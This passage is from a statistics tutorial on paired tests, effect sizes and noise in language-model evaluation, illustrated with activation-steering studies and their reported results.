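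McNemar's test can give a large p-value even when many answers change. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares two models on Winogrande, a test of commonsense reasoning. On 241 questions, exactly one of the models was right, and these split 121 to 120. The paper estimates that it would take about 2.4 million questions to show which model is more accurate, but the models are far from interchangeable, since they differ on those 241 questions. An intervention could likewise fix 121 answers and break 120, which would leave accuracy almost unchanged and produce a large p-value.

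The version of the test can also matter near the cutoff. For one pair of models on another benchmark, *Resolution Diagnostics* reports p = 0.049 from the common chi-squared approximation and p = 0.054 from the exact test. Fagerland and colleagues calculated how often each version gives a false alarm in 9,595 scenarios with no true difference. At a nominal 5%, the exact test's false alarm rate never exceeded 3.7%, so it is too cautious and misses real effects. The approximation's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but never exceeded 5.4%. They recommend a compromise called the mid-p test, which subtracts the probability of the observed result from the two-sided exact p-value. Its false alarm rate never exceeded 5%. In one of their medical examples, a lung complication appeared in 7 children after a transplant and disappeared in 1. The exact test gives 0.070 and the mid-p test 0.039.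 For the ten prompts, the mid-p value is 0.065 instead of 0.109.

### Ranking the changes

The signed-rank test, which Frank Wilcoxon introduced in the 1940s, keeps some information about size. On the ten prompts it goes as follows.

1. Put the changes in order of size, ignoring their signs: 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 3.0, 4.0.
2. Give them ranks from 1 to 10.
3. Add up the ranks of the rises (1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36) and of the falls (9 + 10 = 19).
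4. Compare the two sums with what chance would produce. If each rank were equally likely to belong to a rise or a fall, there would be 1,024 equally likely ways to assign the signs, and 442 of them give sums at least as unequal as 36 and 19. The two-sided p-value is 442/1,024, or about 0.43.

The *rank-biserial correlation* is the difference between the two rank sums divided by their total, here (36 − 19)/55 = 0.31. It is an effect size for the test and ranges from −1, when every prompt's value falls, to +1, when every prompt's value rises.

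The two large losses have weakened the case for the intervention, since the p-value rose from 0.109 to 0.43. The rank sums still favour a rise, although the mean change is −0.34. The size of the two losses affects the test only through their ranks, 9 and 10. If the losses had been −0.9 and −1.0, or −30 and −40, the ranks, the p-value and the correlation would have been the same, but the mean would have been +0.17 in the first case and −6.64 in the second.

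The signed-rank test limits how much losses can count. In the worst case for the intervention, every loss is larger than every gain. If *k* of *n* prompts rise, the rises then have ranks 1 to *k*, which add up to *k*(*k* + 1)/2 out of a total of *n*(*n* + 1)/2. When *n* is large, this is more than half of the total if *k*/*n* is above about 0.71, the square root of one half. The test therefore favours the intervention once about 71% of prompts rise, however large the losses are. People often describe the test as taking magnitude into account, and readers who rely on that description may miss the large losses they were worried about.

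The signed-rank test can give stronger evidence than the sign test when the reversed items are mild. Geyer works through 15 differences, of which 12 are positive, so the direction share is 80%. The three negative differences have ranks 2, 4 and 5, which leaves 109 of the 120 rank points on the positive side and gives a rank-biserial correlation of 0.82. The sign test gives p = 0.035 for these data, and the signed-rank test gives p = 0.003, almost the same as the t-test. On the ten prompts, which had the same direction share, the signed-rank test gave weaker evidence than the sign test. The signed-rank test distinguishes small reversals from large ones, but not large ones from enormous ones.

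### Symmetry and the Hodges–Lehmann estimate

The null hypothesis of the signed-rank test is that the changes are distributed symmetrically around zero. If an intervention has no effect and the two results for each prompt differ only by noise, this symmetry is automatic, so a small p-value is good evidence that the intervention has some effect. Researchers usually want to conclude more, for instance that the median or the mean rose. To do so, they must assume that the changes would be symmetric around their centre even if the intervention worked. Geyer writes that for skewed data "the Wilcoxon test is bogus, but the sign test is valid".

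When the changes are not symmetrically distributed, the test compares how often the average of two changes is above zero with how often it is below. The averages come from every pair of prompts, including each prompt paired with itself, so ten prompts give 55 averages. The number of positive averages always equals the rank sum of the rises. Here, 36 averages come from two rises and are positive, and the other 19 involve at least one of the large losses and are negative.

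The median of these averages is the Hodges–Lehmann estimate, the measure of typical change that goes with the signed-rank test. Hodges and Lehmann (1963) developed it in *Estimates of Location Based on Rank Tests*. For the ten prompts it is +0.30, close to the ordinary median of +0.35 and far from the mean. All three estimate the same number when the distribution is symmetric, but not when it is skewed, and then even the two medians can have opposite signs. For example, with six small gains and four losses that are all larger than the gains, the median change is positive, but 34 of the 55 averages are negative, so the Hodges–Lehmann estimate is negative.

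*Wilcoxon signed rank test and its requirements*, a post on the mailing list for the statistics software R, makes the same point and describes a case where the test still works. If the intervention either helps everyone or harms everyone, apart from measurement error, every reasonable measure of the centre moves in the same direction, and the signed-rank test is a reliable guide to the median. In a steering experiment, that assumption is usually in doubt. A direction share of 80%, for example, gives some reason to think that the vector helps some prompts and harms others.

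Statisticians like the signed-rank test because it loses little efficiency when its symmetry assumption holds. Hodges and Lehmann (1956), in *The Efficiency of Some Nonparametric Competitors of the t-Test*, proved that for any continuous symmetric distribution its large-sample efficiency relative to the t-test is at least 0.864. For a normal distribution it is about 0.95, compared with 0.64 for the sign test. The associated Hodges–Lehmann estimate also resists outliers. Geyer measures this resistance by the breakdown point, the fraction of the data that could take any value without sending the estimate to infinity. It is zero for the mean, one half for the median, and about 29% for the Hodges–Lehmann estimate. Geyer calls the outlying values "junk", which is fair for a mistyped measurement but not for a prompt on which steering lowered the target answer by 40 logits. An estimate that can't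 respond to such a result is a poor choice for checking whether the intervention is safe.

Zero differences also complicate the ranking, and Wilcoxon dropped them. John Pratt noticed in 1959 that, with zeros dropped, shifting all the data upwards can make the evidence for a rise look weaker. He proposed ranking the zeros with the other differences, then leaving their ranks out of the sums. Dey and colleagues add a third rule, which treats zeros as evidence against a rise. For the heart-rate data with 12 unchanged patients instead of 2, the two-sided p-values are 0.011 with Wilcoxon's rule, 0.005 with Pratt's and 0.041 with the third. Papers that run this test on coarse grades, where ties are common, should name the rule they used.

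Ranks add no information for yes/no outcomes, because every changed prompt changes by the same amount. In the safety example, all 32 changed prompts share the average rank of 16.5, so the rank sums are 28 × 16.5 for the prompts that improved and 4 × 16.5 for those that got worse. The exact p-value is 0.00002, the same as McNemar's. The rank-biserial correlation is 0.75, which is the 87.5% of changed prompts that improved minus the 12.5% that got worse.

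### Tests that use the actual sizes

The paired t-test is one of three common methods that use the mean change. It divides the mean change by its standard error to test the null hypothesis that the mean is zero. It assumes that the changes are normally distributed, or that there are enough of them for their average to be. On the ten prompts, *t* is −0.34/0.54 = −0.63 and p is about 0.54.

A sign-flip permutation test doesn't assume that the changes follow a bell curve. It flips the signs of the actual changes in every possible combination and counts how many combinations give a total at least as far from zero as the real one. The null hypothesis is that the two results for each prompt are exchangeable, meaning that swapping the labels "with" and "without" would not change their distribution. For the ten prompts, 540 of the 1,024 combinations give a total of 3.4 or more in either direction,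 so p is 0.53. In 512 of those 540, the changes of 3.0 and 4.0 have the same sign, which is enough on its own to push the total that far. The p-value therefore mostly reflects the 50% chance that those two changes have the same sign.

The sign test and Wilcoxon's signed-rank test are special cases of this procedure. Replacing each change with +1 or −1 before flipping the signs gives the sign test, and replacing each change with its signed rank gives Wilcoxon's test. This is why all three give the same exact p-value for yes/no data.

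The bootstrap instead draws ten changes at random from the ten observed, with replacement, and repeats this thousands of times to see how much the mean varies. It gives a 95% interval of roughly −1.5 to +0.5 for the mean change. To get a p-value, one first shifts the changes so that their mean is zero, which makes the null hypothesis about the mean alone. The method is fragile with so few prompts. About one resample in nine contains neither of the two large losses, and every such resample shows a clear gain. A different set of ten prompts could also have missed the large losses and shown a gain.

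None of these results is significant with ten prompts. If each of the ten values occurred ten times, in a hundred independent prompts, the conclusion would depend on the choice of test.

| Test | Null hypothesis | p, 10 prompts | p, 100 prompts | Side favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | Rises and falls are equally likely | 0.11 | 0.000000001 | Rise |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | Changes are symmetric around zero | 0.43 | 0.014 | Rise |
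| Sign-flip permutation | The two results for each prompt are exchangeable | 0.53 | 0.04 | Fall |
| Paired t | The mean change is zero | 0.54 | 0.04 | Fall |

From identical data, a paper that ran only the signed-rank test could report a significant improvement, while one that ran only the t-test could report a significant deterioration. Both calculations would be correct, because most prompts rose while the average fell. Switching tests because the data "aren't normal" is common advice, but it also changes the hypothesis being tested, which can change the conclusion when the differences are skewed.

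Software can help users avoid this mistake. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, offers the sign-flip test, the bootstrap with shifted data and McNemar's test, and reports each with a bootstrap interval for the mean paired difference. A user who runs McNemar's test on the 1,000 prompts therefore also sees the drop of 2.4 points. For the sign-flip test, the library tries every combination of signs for up to 12 items and a random sample of combinations for larger sets.

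All of these tests assume that the prompts are independent, and switching to ranks does not help if they aren't. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* makes this point about models compared on overlapping data.

### A steering experiment built on the sign test

In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) base their main claims about steering on a sign test. They gave models short stories in which something goes wrong and asked whether a particular person deserves no, low, medium or high responsibility or blame. In one story, a general orders a strike on either of two abandoned buildings and lets a platoon leader choose. The platoon leader knows workers are cleaning inside one and picks it anyway.

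Psychological theories of blame hold that people judge someone more harshly if the person acted intentionally, acted voluntarily, could foresee the outcome, could have prevented it, or had a duty to prevent it. Yu and colleagues tested whether language models represent these five factors internally and whether the representations affect the models' judgments as the theories predict. For each factor, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the model's activations whether the factor is present. The probe's weights define a direction in the activations. The researchers removed the part of this direction that it shared with the other factors' probes and scaled the rest to length one.

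They then added this direction, multiplied by 8, to the activations at one layer, just as the model was about to write its answer. Strengthening a factor should raise the judgment, and subtracting the direction should lower it. Because "no" can't go lower and "high" can't go higher, they pushed "no" judgments only up and "high" judgments only down. They pushed "low" and "medium" judgments both ways, in separate runs.

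A question counted as a success only if the answer moved at least one level in the predicted direction, and for "low" and "medium" judgments both pushes had to work. If the answer stayed the same, the question counted as a failure and remained in the total. A one-sided exact binomial test then compared the number of successes with what a success probability of one half would produce. Yu and colleagues ran the test three times for each setting, measuring the movement against

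- the model's answer without any change to its activations,
- its answer after they added a random direction of the same length, and
- its answer after they added a direction from a probe trained on shuffled labels.

A setting passed only if p was below 0.01 in all three comparisons. With 1,000 questions, this takes at least 538 successes in each.

Yu and colleagues ran the experiment on five models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. They tested five factors and two kinds of judgment in each model, giving 50 settings at each depth in the network. At 60% of the way through the layers, 33 of the 50 passed, compared with only 6 at 20% depth and 9 at the final layer. Intention and obligation did best, passing in every model for both responsibility and blame at 60% and 80% depth. Controllability passed least often. Foreknowledge passed for both kinds of judgment in the two Llama models but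 only for responsibility in the two Qwen models. When they changed the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason, some settings still passed, mostly in the Llama models, but the results were much less consistent.

This is a direction-only design, but a demanding one. Because ties are failures, it is the test of the median that Dey and colleagues recommend, and because the outcome has only four levels, every success is a flip. An intervention that nudged every probability by a tenth of a point would leave the labels alone and fail. A pass therefore implies a certain minimum size, namely that most answers moved by at least one level, and moved relative to a random push of the same strength. For intention and obligation, that is strong evidence that the directions influence the judgments as predicted. (The p-values treat questions about the same story as independent,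 which the paper acknowledges.)

A failure is harder to interpret. If 45% of answers moved as predicted and the other 55% did not change, the setting would fail even though no answer moved the wrong way. With these ties dropped, the same result would be overwhelmingly significant. Yu and colleagues accept this and describe a failed test as insufficient evidence, not as proof that the factor has no influence. But their chart shows only whether each setting passed, so a reader can't tell a setting where 45% of questions succeeded from one where none did.

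They also write that the tests "do not quantify the magnitude of judgment changes". In an appendix, they therefore score the four levels from 0 to 3 and report the average change in the predicted direction at five steering strengths from 1 to 16. The average generally grows with the strength, most of all in Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-4B. They warn that a positive average doesn't imply that the sign test passes. Suppose a push raises 40 of 100 judgments by three levels and leaves the rest unchanged. The average change is 1.2 levels, which is large on a four-level scale, but the test fails. If another push raises 70 judgments by one level and lowers 30 by two, the test passes with p = 0.00004, but the average change is only 0.1 levels.

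The averages in the appendix don't show which of these cases resembles the real data, because each curve pools all five factors and all five depths. Each curve also measures change only against the model's unaltered answers, not against the random or shuffled directions. So the paper shows that strengthening "intention" at 60% depth moved most judgments of blame upwards, but not whether it typically moved them from "low" to "medium" or from "low" to "high". Drawing the curves already required computing the average for each setting, so the paper could have reported it beside the pass or fail result without further experiments.

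## Effect sizes and the choice of scale

An effect size, unlike a p-value, doesn't change systematically as prompts are added. The simplest is the raw mean difference, the average item-level change in the units of the outcome. For the ten prompts it is −0.34 logits. This figure is useful to readers who know how much a shift of a third of a logit affects an answer, but it can't be compared directly with a change on a five-point coherence scale.

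### Dividing by a standard deviation

To get rid of the units, many papers divide the mean change by the standard deviation of the changes:

d_z = mean change / standard deviation of the changes

The effect size d_z is the paired version of Cohen's d. For the ten prompts it is −0.34/1.70 = −0.20, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.8 to +0.4. It equals the paired t statistic divided by the square root of the number of prompts, so, as Lakens points out, readers can calculate d_z from any paper that reports both.

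Dividing the mean change by the standard deviation of the changes also removes information about how large the changes are. When the changes follow a bell curve, the resulting ratio, d_z, determines the direction share, so the two carry the same information. Caldwell and Vigotsky (2020), in *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science*, therefore class d_z as a signal-to-noise measure rather than a measure of magnitude. They suggest that researchers who want to describe consistency report the probability of improvement instead, because readers find it easier to understand.

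A very large d_z can accompany a trivial effect. In the earlier example, where the probability rose from 30.0% to 30.1% on 100 prompts, the logit difference rose by only about 0.005. If those increases had a standard deviation of 0.001, d_z would be 5. By Jacob Cohen's benchmarks, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Lakens calls these benchmarks arbitrary and gives an example of an important effect with a small d, an intervention that reliably reduces suicides with a d of only 0.1.

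Inflated values of d_z arise more easily with language models than with people. If the scores have the same standard deviation σ with and without the intervention, and correlate at *r*, the changes have a standard deviation of σ√(2(1 − *r*)), which is the denominator of d_z. A model given the same prompt with a slight change to its activations will return almost the same score, so *r* is close to 1, the denominator is close to zero, and d_z can be arbitrarily large.

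Two rows of results in *Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) show how d_z can hide a difference in size. Shi asked Qwen2.5-7B whether actions in short moral scenarios were acceptable, framing some questions around a rule and others around the consequences. Probes on the model's activations gave one direction that tracked this framing and another that tracked whether the correct judgment was permissive. Shi added each direction to the activations at layer 10 with a strength of 60 and measured the change in the log-odds of "acceptable" or "yes" against "unacceptable" or "no". The figures below are for 60 rule-framed questions with a permissive correct answer.

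| Direction added | Mean shift in logits | Standard deviation | d_z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | +2.03 | 1.97 | 1.03 |
| Permissiveness | +1.11 | 1.05 | 1.06 |

The two values of d_z are almost equal, and both imply a direction share of about 85% if the shifts are normally distributed. But the framing direction moved the answers nearly twice as far. On average, it multiplied the odds of "acceptable" by about 7.6, compared with about 3 for the permissiveness direction.

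The paper's abstract gives the causal effect of the framing direction as "Cohen's d > 1.0", which holds for three of the four groups of questions. In the fourth, consequence-framed questions with a permissive answer, Shi subtracted the direction and got a mean shift of −0.64 and a d_z of −0.40. The raw figures are also inconsistent, since a separate table comparing layers lists a mean shift of −1.08, not +2.03, for rule-framed permissive questions at layer 10 and strength 60. The sizes need checking before anyone builds on them.

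### Dividing by the spread of the starting scores

Another version of d divides the mean change by the standard deviation of the scores before the intervention. Caldwell and Vigotsky compare the two versions on a pair of invented training programmes from an earlier paper. Both programmes raise the average score by 3.0, and the starting scores have a standard deviation of 6.05.

| | Programme 1 | Programme 2 |
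|---|---|---|
| Mean change | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Mean change ÷ spread of starting scores | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean change ÷ spread of changes (d_z) | 11.62 | 0.25 |
| Probability that a person improves | over 99% | 60% |

An effect size of 0.5 means that the average gain would move someone from the middle of the group to the 69th percentile. The 11.62 can't be read this way, because it is that large only because the individual gains were so similar, and it would wrongly place that person above practically everyone. Lakens's film ratings give a d_z of 1.50, but 1.13 when the divisor is the spread of the ratings themselves. Papers often call either version "Cohen's d", so readers have to check the divisor. *Is "sky" bluer than "grass" is green?* (2026), a study of word–colour associations, reports both d_z and a version based on the average spread of the two conditions.

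An effect size computed by dividing the average gain by the standard deviation of the starting scores depends heavily on the choice of prompts. If the prompts are near-identical templated questions whose starting scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, an average gain of 1 logit is two standard deviations. On a mixed set with a standard deviation of 3, the same gain is a third of a standard deviation, even though the intervention raised each prompt's score by the same amount. Caldwell and Vigotsky recommend reporting raw units wherever readers can interpret them, with standardized figures as a supplement. Steering papers can usually follow this advice, since logits and percentage points have a definite meaning.

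### Logits or percentage points

A raw difference still depends on the choice of scale, because a logit is worth far more percentage points near 50% than near 100%.

| Probability before | After a gain of 1 logit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73.1% | 23.1 |
| 90% | 96.1% | 6.1 |
| 99% | 99.6% | 0.6 |

*Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of competing objectives in Llama 2, gives the example of raising a probability from 99% to 99.9999%. This takes 9.22 logits, although the probability rises by less than one percentage point. About the same change in logits would raise a probability from 1% to 99%.

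An intervention can therefore have a positive average effect on one scale and a negative one on the other, as an example with two invented prompts shows.

| | Without | With | Change in logits | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 99% | 99.99% | +4.6 | +1.0 |
| Prompt B | 60% | 30% | −1.3 | −30.0 |
| Mean | | | +1.7 | −14.5 |

The direction share is 50% on both scales. The only answer that flipped was on prompt B, and it flipped away from the target. The logit average is positive because of prompt A, where the chance of a wrong answer fell from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand. A user who asks the question a few times would not notice that improvement, but a company that answers it a million times a day would have about 100 wrong answers a day instead of 10,000. So the more relevant average depends on the purpose.

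The choice of scale also affects conclusions about which parts of a model matter. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) studies how GPT-2 XL recalls facts by replacing activations from one prompt with those from another at different positions. It uses a ratio to measure how strongly the effect concentrates on the last token of the subject's name. With one way of corrupting the prompt, the ratio is 4.33 in probability and 1.22 in logit difference. With another, the ratios are 1.74 and 0.77, so that position looks more important than what it is compared with when the effect is measured in probability, but less important when it is measured in logit difference.

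Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference for exploring a model's internals and are wary of measures that only register a change of answer. Several components usually contribute to an answer, so such a measure can miss a large contribution that isn't enough to change the answer, or attribute the whole effect to the one that happened to cross the threshold. They still consider accuracy a good fit for confirming a finished explanation, because whether the model gets the question right is, in a sense, what researchers care about. They also advise using several metrics, since calculating them takes little compute compared with running the model.

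Shi uses logits because the model gave "acceptable" a probability below 10% in 59% of the test questions, and the paper says this makes shifts in probability negligible. The shifts are negligible only for the most extreme questions. An increase of 2.03 logits raises a probability from 0.1% to 0.8%, from 1% to 7%, or from 10% to 46%. And if steering does leave most probabilities almost unchanged, readers who care about the model's behaviour need to know that.

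### Finding something to compare a size with

Reporting how the answers changed is the most direct way to show what a logit shift means in practice. In Shi's benchmark, steering along the framing direction raised overall accuracy from 61.3% to 65.0%. This gain of 3.7 points looks more modest than a d above 1. Shi also wrote ten pairs of questions in which the rule-framed and consequence-framed versions had opposite correct answers. Steering corrected three of the rule-framed answers, raising the score from 4 to 7 out of 10. It shifted the consequence-framed questions by 2.61 logits on average but flipped none of the ten answers. Shi suggests that the model was already correct and too confident for steering to change its answers, which could explain the eight questions it had right but not the two it had wrong.

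Random vectors give another comparison, because steering with almost any vector changes the output somewhat. At a strength of 40, Shi's framing direction changed the logit difference by 1.72 on average, ignoring signs, while two random directions changed it by 0.78 and 0.64. The framing direction was thus 2.2 to 2.7 times as disruptive. But averages of absolute changes do not show whether the answers moved as predicted. A vector that raises the logit difference by 0.7 on half of the questions and lowers it by 0.7 on the other half scores 0.7, although its mean effect is zero. The random vectors' averages therefore can't be compared with the signed shifts at strength 60. Reporting the signed mean for all three directions at one strength would have been more informative.

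Researchers can also compare steering with a change to the prompt. Shi reworded 60 consequence-framed questions as rule-framed ones and found that this shifted the logit difference by about as much as steering did. The comparison is helpful because readers have some sense of what rewording a question does, and because rewording is easier than steering, so a developer would try it first.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, define effect size relative to an intervention known to work. They gave two models prompts with ten worked examples of a task, such as English words with Spanish translations, but shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then tried to restore the correct behaviour with a steering vector. The reference intervention replaced the activations at the end of the prompt,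 at every remaining layer, with those from the unshuffled prompt. With this intervention, both models chose the target answer on all 64 test prompts.

For each prompt *i*, Δᵢ is the gain from steering and *G*ᵢ is the gain from the reference patch. Both are measured as changes in the log-probability of the target answer minus that of an alternative. The normalized effect over *n* prompts is

E = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / (G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₙ)

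A value of 0 means no average improvement, and 1 means the same average improvement as the reference. Values can exceed 1 because the reference is not an upper limit.

| | Qwen2.5-7B, present to past tense | Llama-3.1-8B, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gain from the reference patch | 4.41 | 2.64 |
| Normalized effect of steering | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Mean gain from steering (the product) | 2.40 | 2.17 |
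| Normalized effect of a random vector of equal length | 0.18 | −0.32 |

Steering looks considerably more successful in Llama than in Qwen on the normalized scale, although the confidence intervals overlap. But the raw gain was slightly larger in Qwen. Llama's normalized score is higher because the reference patch produced a smaller gain in that model. A paper that normalizes should therefore also report the size of the reference gain, as Shih and colleagues do. The 46.7% drop in logit difference that Makelov and colleagues reported is also a normalized effect, with the model's own starting score as the reference, so that score should be reported too.

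The formula divides one average by another instead of averaging a ratio for each prompt. This prevents a single prompt with a small reference gain from dominating the result. If steering gained 1 on a prompt where the reference gained only 0.01, the ratio for that prompt would be 100. But because it uses averages, the normalized effect hides how the gains are distributed across prompts.

### The smallest effect that matters

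These comparisons don't show whether an effect is large enough to act on. To judge that, researchers can choose a smallest effect of interest before the experiment and check where the confidence interval falls relative to it. Suppose a developer decides that a safety measure must cut the rate of harmful answers by at least 5 percentage points to be worth adopting. A drop of 1.2 points with an interval from 0.8 to 1.6 is real but too small. If the drop is 4 points with an interval from −1 to 9, the result is inconclusive because the interval includes both zero and values above 5.

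Medical researchers have long experience with such thresholds. *Exploring perceptions of meaningfulness in visual representations of bivariate relationships* lists several ways to choose one, including reviews of earlier research, panels of the people affected and, where neither is practical, a pilot study. In *Minimal changes in health status questionnaires*, de Vet, Terwee and colleagues (2006) warn against confusing the smallest change a questionnaire can detect with the smallest that matters to patients. Some rules based on the spread of scores address only detection. De Vet and colleagues prefer thresholds tied to an outside judgment, such as whether patients say they feel better, because only these include a definition of importance.

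The equivalent for steering would be the smallest change in logit difference at which readers notice that the answers have become, say, more honest. Vach and Saxer (2024), in *Anchor-based minimal important difference values are often sensitive to the distribution*, argue that a clinical threshold of this kind should not depend on which treatment the patients in the original study received, but find that many methods of calculating one do not meet this requirement. A threshold derived from one steering vector may therefore be wrong for a vector whose effects have a different distribution.

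### Effects at different steering strengths

All of these effect sizes also depend on the steering strength. Shih and colleagues used vectors that were 77 times as long as the typical difference in activations between a shuffled and a correct prompt in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. When they shortened the vectors to the length of that difference, the normalized effect dropped from 0.54 to 0.01 in Qwen and from 0.82 to 0.02 in Llama. A dose-response curve, which plots the effect at a range of strengths, shows how much steering an effect requires.

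Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derived the shape of these curves for a simplified language model and tested the predictions on eleven real ones. In the simplified model, the overall probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve, while the probability of most individual words rises, peaks and then falls as a few words take most of the probability. The peak comes at a different strength for each prompt, so at any one strength the probability may still be rising for some prompts and already falling for others. In the real models, the concept curves were mostly S-shaped, with exceptions where punctuation displaced the words related to the concept.

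They also calculated the damage to the model's general ability to predict text. At small steering strengths, this damage grows with the square of the strength, while the intended effect grows roughly in proportion to the strength. Doubling a small strength therefore roughly doubles the intended effect and quadruples the damage.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that at extreme steering strengths, the output scores stop depending on the prompt and approach values set by the steering vector alone. If every prompt ends up at the same logit difference *c*, each item-level change is *c* minus that prompt's starting logit difference, and the direction share is the fraction of prompts that started below *c*. The changes would then vary across prompts only because the starting points did. Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend first finding the strength at which the output visibly degenerates, then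 choosing the best strength below it that keeps the loss of quality within a set limit.

A single number can't capture a curve of this kind. A fitted slope, such as the one Tan and colleagues use, can miss an effect entirely. If a prompt's logit difference changes by 0, +2, +3, +2 and 0 at strengths 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the slope is zero, even though steering worked at strengths 1, 2 and 3.

Comparisons between two settings have a similar problem. Pharmacologists distinguish a drug's efficacy, the largest effect it can have, from its potency, which is higher if a smaller dose produces half of that effect. In the simplest dose-response model, the effect at dose α is

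effect = E_max × α / (α + EC₅₀)

where E_max is the largest possible effect and EC₅₀ is the dose that produces half of it. Suppose a steering vector has an E_max of 80 percentage points and an EC₅₀ of 4 in ordinary chat. It then works less well when the same model acts as an agent, either because potency fell (EC₅₀ rises to 12) or because efficacy fell (E_max drops to 40).

| Steering strength | Effect in chat | Effect as agent, lower potency | Effect as agent, lower efficacy |
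|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 points | 20 points | 20 points |
| 12 | 60 points | 40 points | 30 points |
| 36 | 72 points | 60 points | 36 points |

Whether potency or efficacy fell, a researcher who tests only strength 4 will find that steering is half as effective in the agent. A higher strength will restore most of the effect if potency fell, but no strength will produce more than 40 points if efficacy fell.

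Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, found that this ambiguity affects real comparisons. Earlier work had compared steering in agents and chatbots using a gain ratio, the effect in the agent divided by the effect in chat, at a single steering strength. Pinto steered six models over a range of strengths in both settings, with about 200 prompts for each, and recorded whether each response showed the target behaviour. In all five combinations of model and behaviour in the main analysis of the gain ratio, the ratio was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others. It ranged from 0.07 to 1.11 for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 0.84 to 10.05 in one experiment on Qwen2.5-7B. Whether agents seem more or less responsive to steering than chatbots therefore depends on the strength the researcher picked.

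The same two experiments show that a gain ratio near 1 can hide a difference between settings. In Llama, the strength needed for half the effect rose from 4.8 in chat to 5.9 in the agent, while in Qwen it fell from 33.0 to 20.6. But the gain ratio was 1.00 for Llama at a strength of 9 and 1.04 for Qwen at a strength of 53, with overlapping confidence intervals.

Pinto proposes reporting the difference between the two half-effect strengths instead. This difference is hard to compare across models because a unit of steering strength means something different in each. It is −886 for Gemma-3-12B and −12 for Qwen, but in both models the agent needed about 62% of the strength required in chat, so the proportion is better for comparing models. In three of the five combinations, the difference also varied with the level of effect at which Pinto measured it, so the agent's curve is not simply the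 chat curve moved sideways.

A fitted midpoint can also be an artefact. In one experiment on OLMo-2-7B, the agent's response was nearly complete at a strength of 30 but had vanished by 43, because the output had become incoherent. The fitted curves gave a shift of +20.4, while the strengths at which the observed responses crossed the halfway mark gave −3.6. Pinto excluded this result, which left Llama as the only model in which the agent clearly needed more steering. The confidence interval for Llama's shift includes zero if the analysis drops the strengths above the paper's validity limit, so the evidence that the shift can go in either direction is weak. The objection to the gain ratio is better supported, because even among the four combinations that don't involve Llama, the ratio is above 1 in some and below 1 in others.

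## Telling real differences between items from noise

Noise can make an item look reversed even though the intervention helped it. Suppose an intervention raises every item's true score by exactly 1 unit, and the measured changes include normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2. A measured change is negative whenever the noise falls below −1, which happens 31% of the time. Researchers would report a direction share of 69% and might try to explain why the intervention lowered the scores of the other 31% of items, even though it raised every item's true score.

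Sampled yes/no outcomes have the same problem. Suppose an intervention raises the probability of some behaviour from 40% to 50% on every prompt, and the researchers sample one answer per condition. The behaviour appears only with the intervention on 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of prompts and only without it on 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. The other 50% are ties, where it appears in both answers or neither. The direction share is therefore 30%, and a fifth of the prompts look reversed, even though the probability rose on all of them.

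The same counts would arise if the model answered each prompt the same way every time, and the intervention reliably switched the behaviour on for 30% of prompts and off for 20%. One answer per prompt in each condition isn't enough to tell the two situations apart. The mean change is ten percentage points in both. As the number of prompts grows, noise tends to average out of the mean, but not out of the counts of positive and negative changes.

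### Running each prompt more than once

Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* splits the score on question *i* into two parts:

sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ

Here xᵢ is the average score the model would get over infinitely many attempts at the question, and εᵢ is the random deviation of one attempt from that average. Averaging *K* answers divides the noise variance by *K*. In the example where every prompt goes from 40% to 50%, the counts change as follows.

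| Answers per condition | Look improved | Tie | Look reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| 10 | 59% | 16% | 25% |
| 100 | 91% | 2% | 7% |

The share of apparent reversals rises at first because extra answers break ties in both directions. Even with 100 answers per condition, 7% of prompts look reversed. If the intervention were switching the behaviour on and off, the shares would stay at 30%, 50% and 20% no matter how many answers the researchers sampled.

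An average needs far fewer repeats. Miller gives the example of a test where the chance of a correct answer varies evenly across questions, from zero to certain. Collecting a second answer per question cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and collecting four answers cuts it by half. More answers can never cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. To reduce the number of repeats, *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends sampling only until the interval around each estimate is narrow enough. In a study of reversals, that would mean collecting most of the extra answers for prompts whose direction is still uncertain.

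Setting the sampling temperature to zero, so that the model always gives its most likely answer, also removes sampling randomness. Miller advises against this unless researchers want to study the model's behaviour at that temperature. At zero temperature, an intervention that raises an answer's probability from 45% to 55% looks like a complete switch, while an increase from 5% to 45% looks like no change.

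### Splitting the variance

Two or more answers per condition are enough to estimate the noise and subtract it:

variance of measured changes = variance of true changes + noise variance

For one item, the noise variance is (s²₁ + s²₀)/*K*, where s²₁ and s²₀ are the variances among its repeated answers with and without the intervention. Researchers average this over the items. Suppose the mean change is +1, the measured changes have a standard deviation of 2.5, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2. The true changes then have a variance of 6.25 − 4 = 2.25, or a standard deviation of 1.5. In the opening example, the measured variance would be about 4 and would come entirely from noise.

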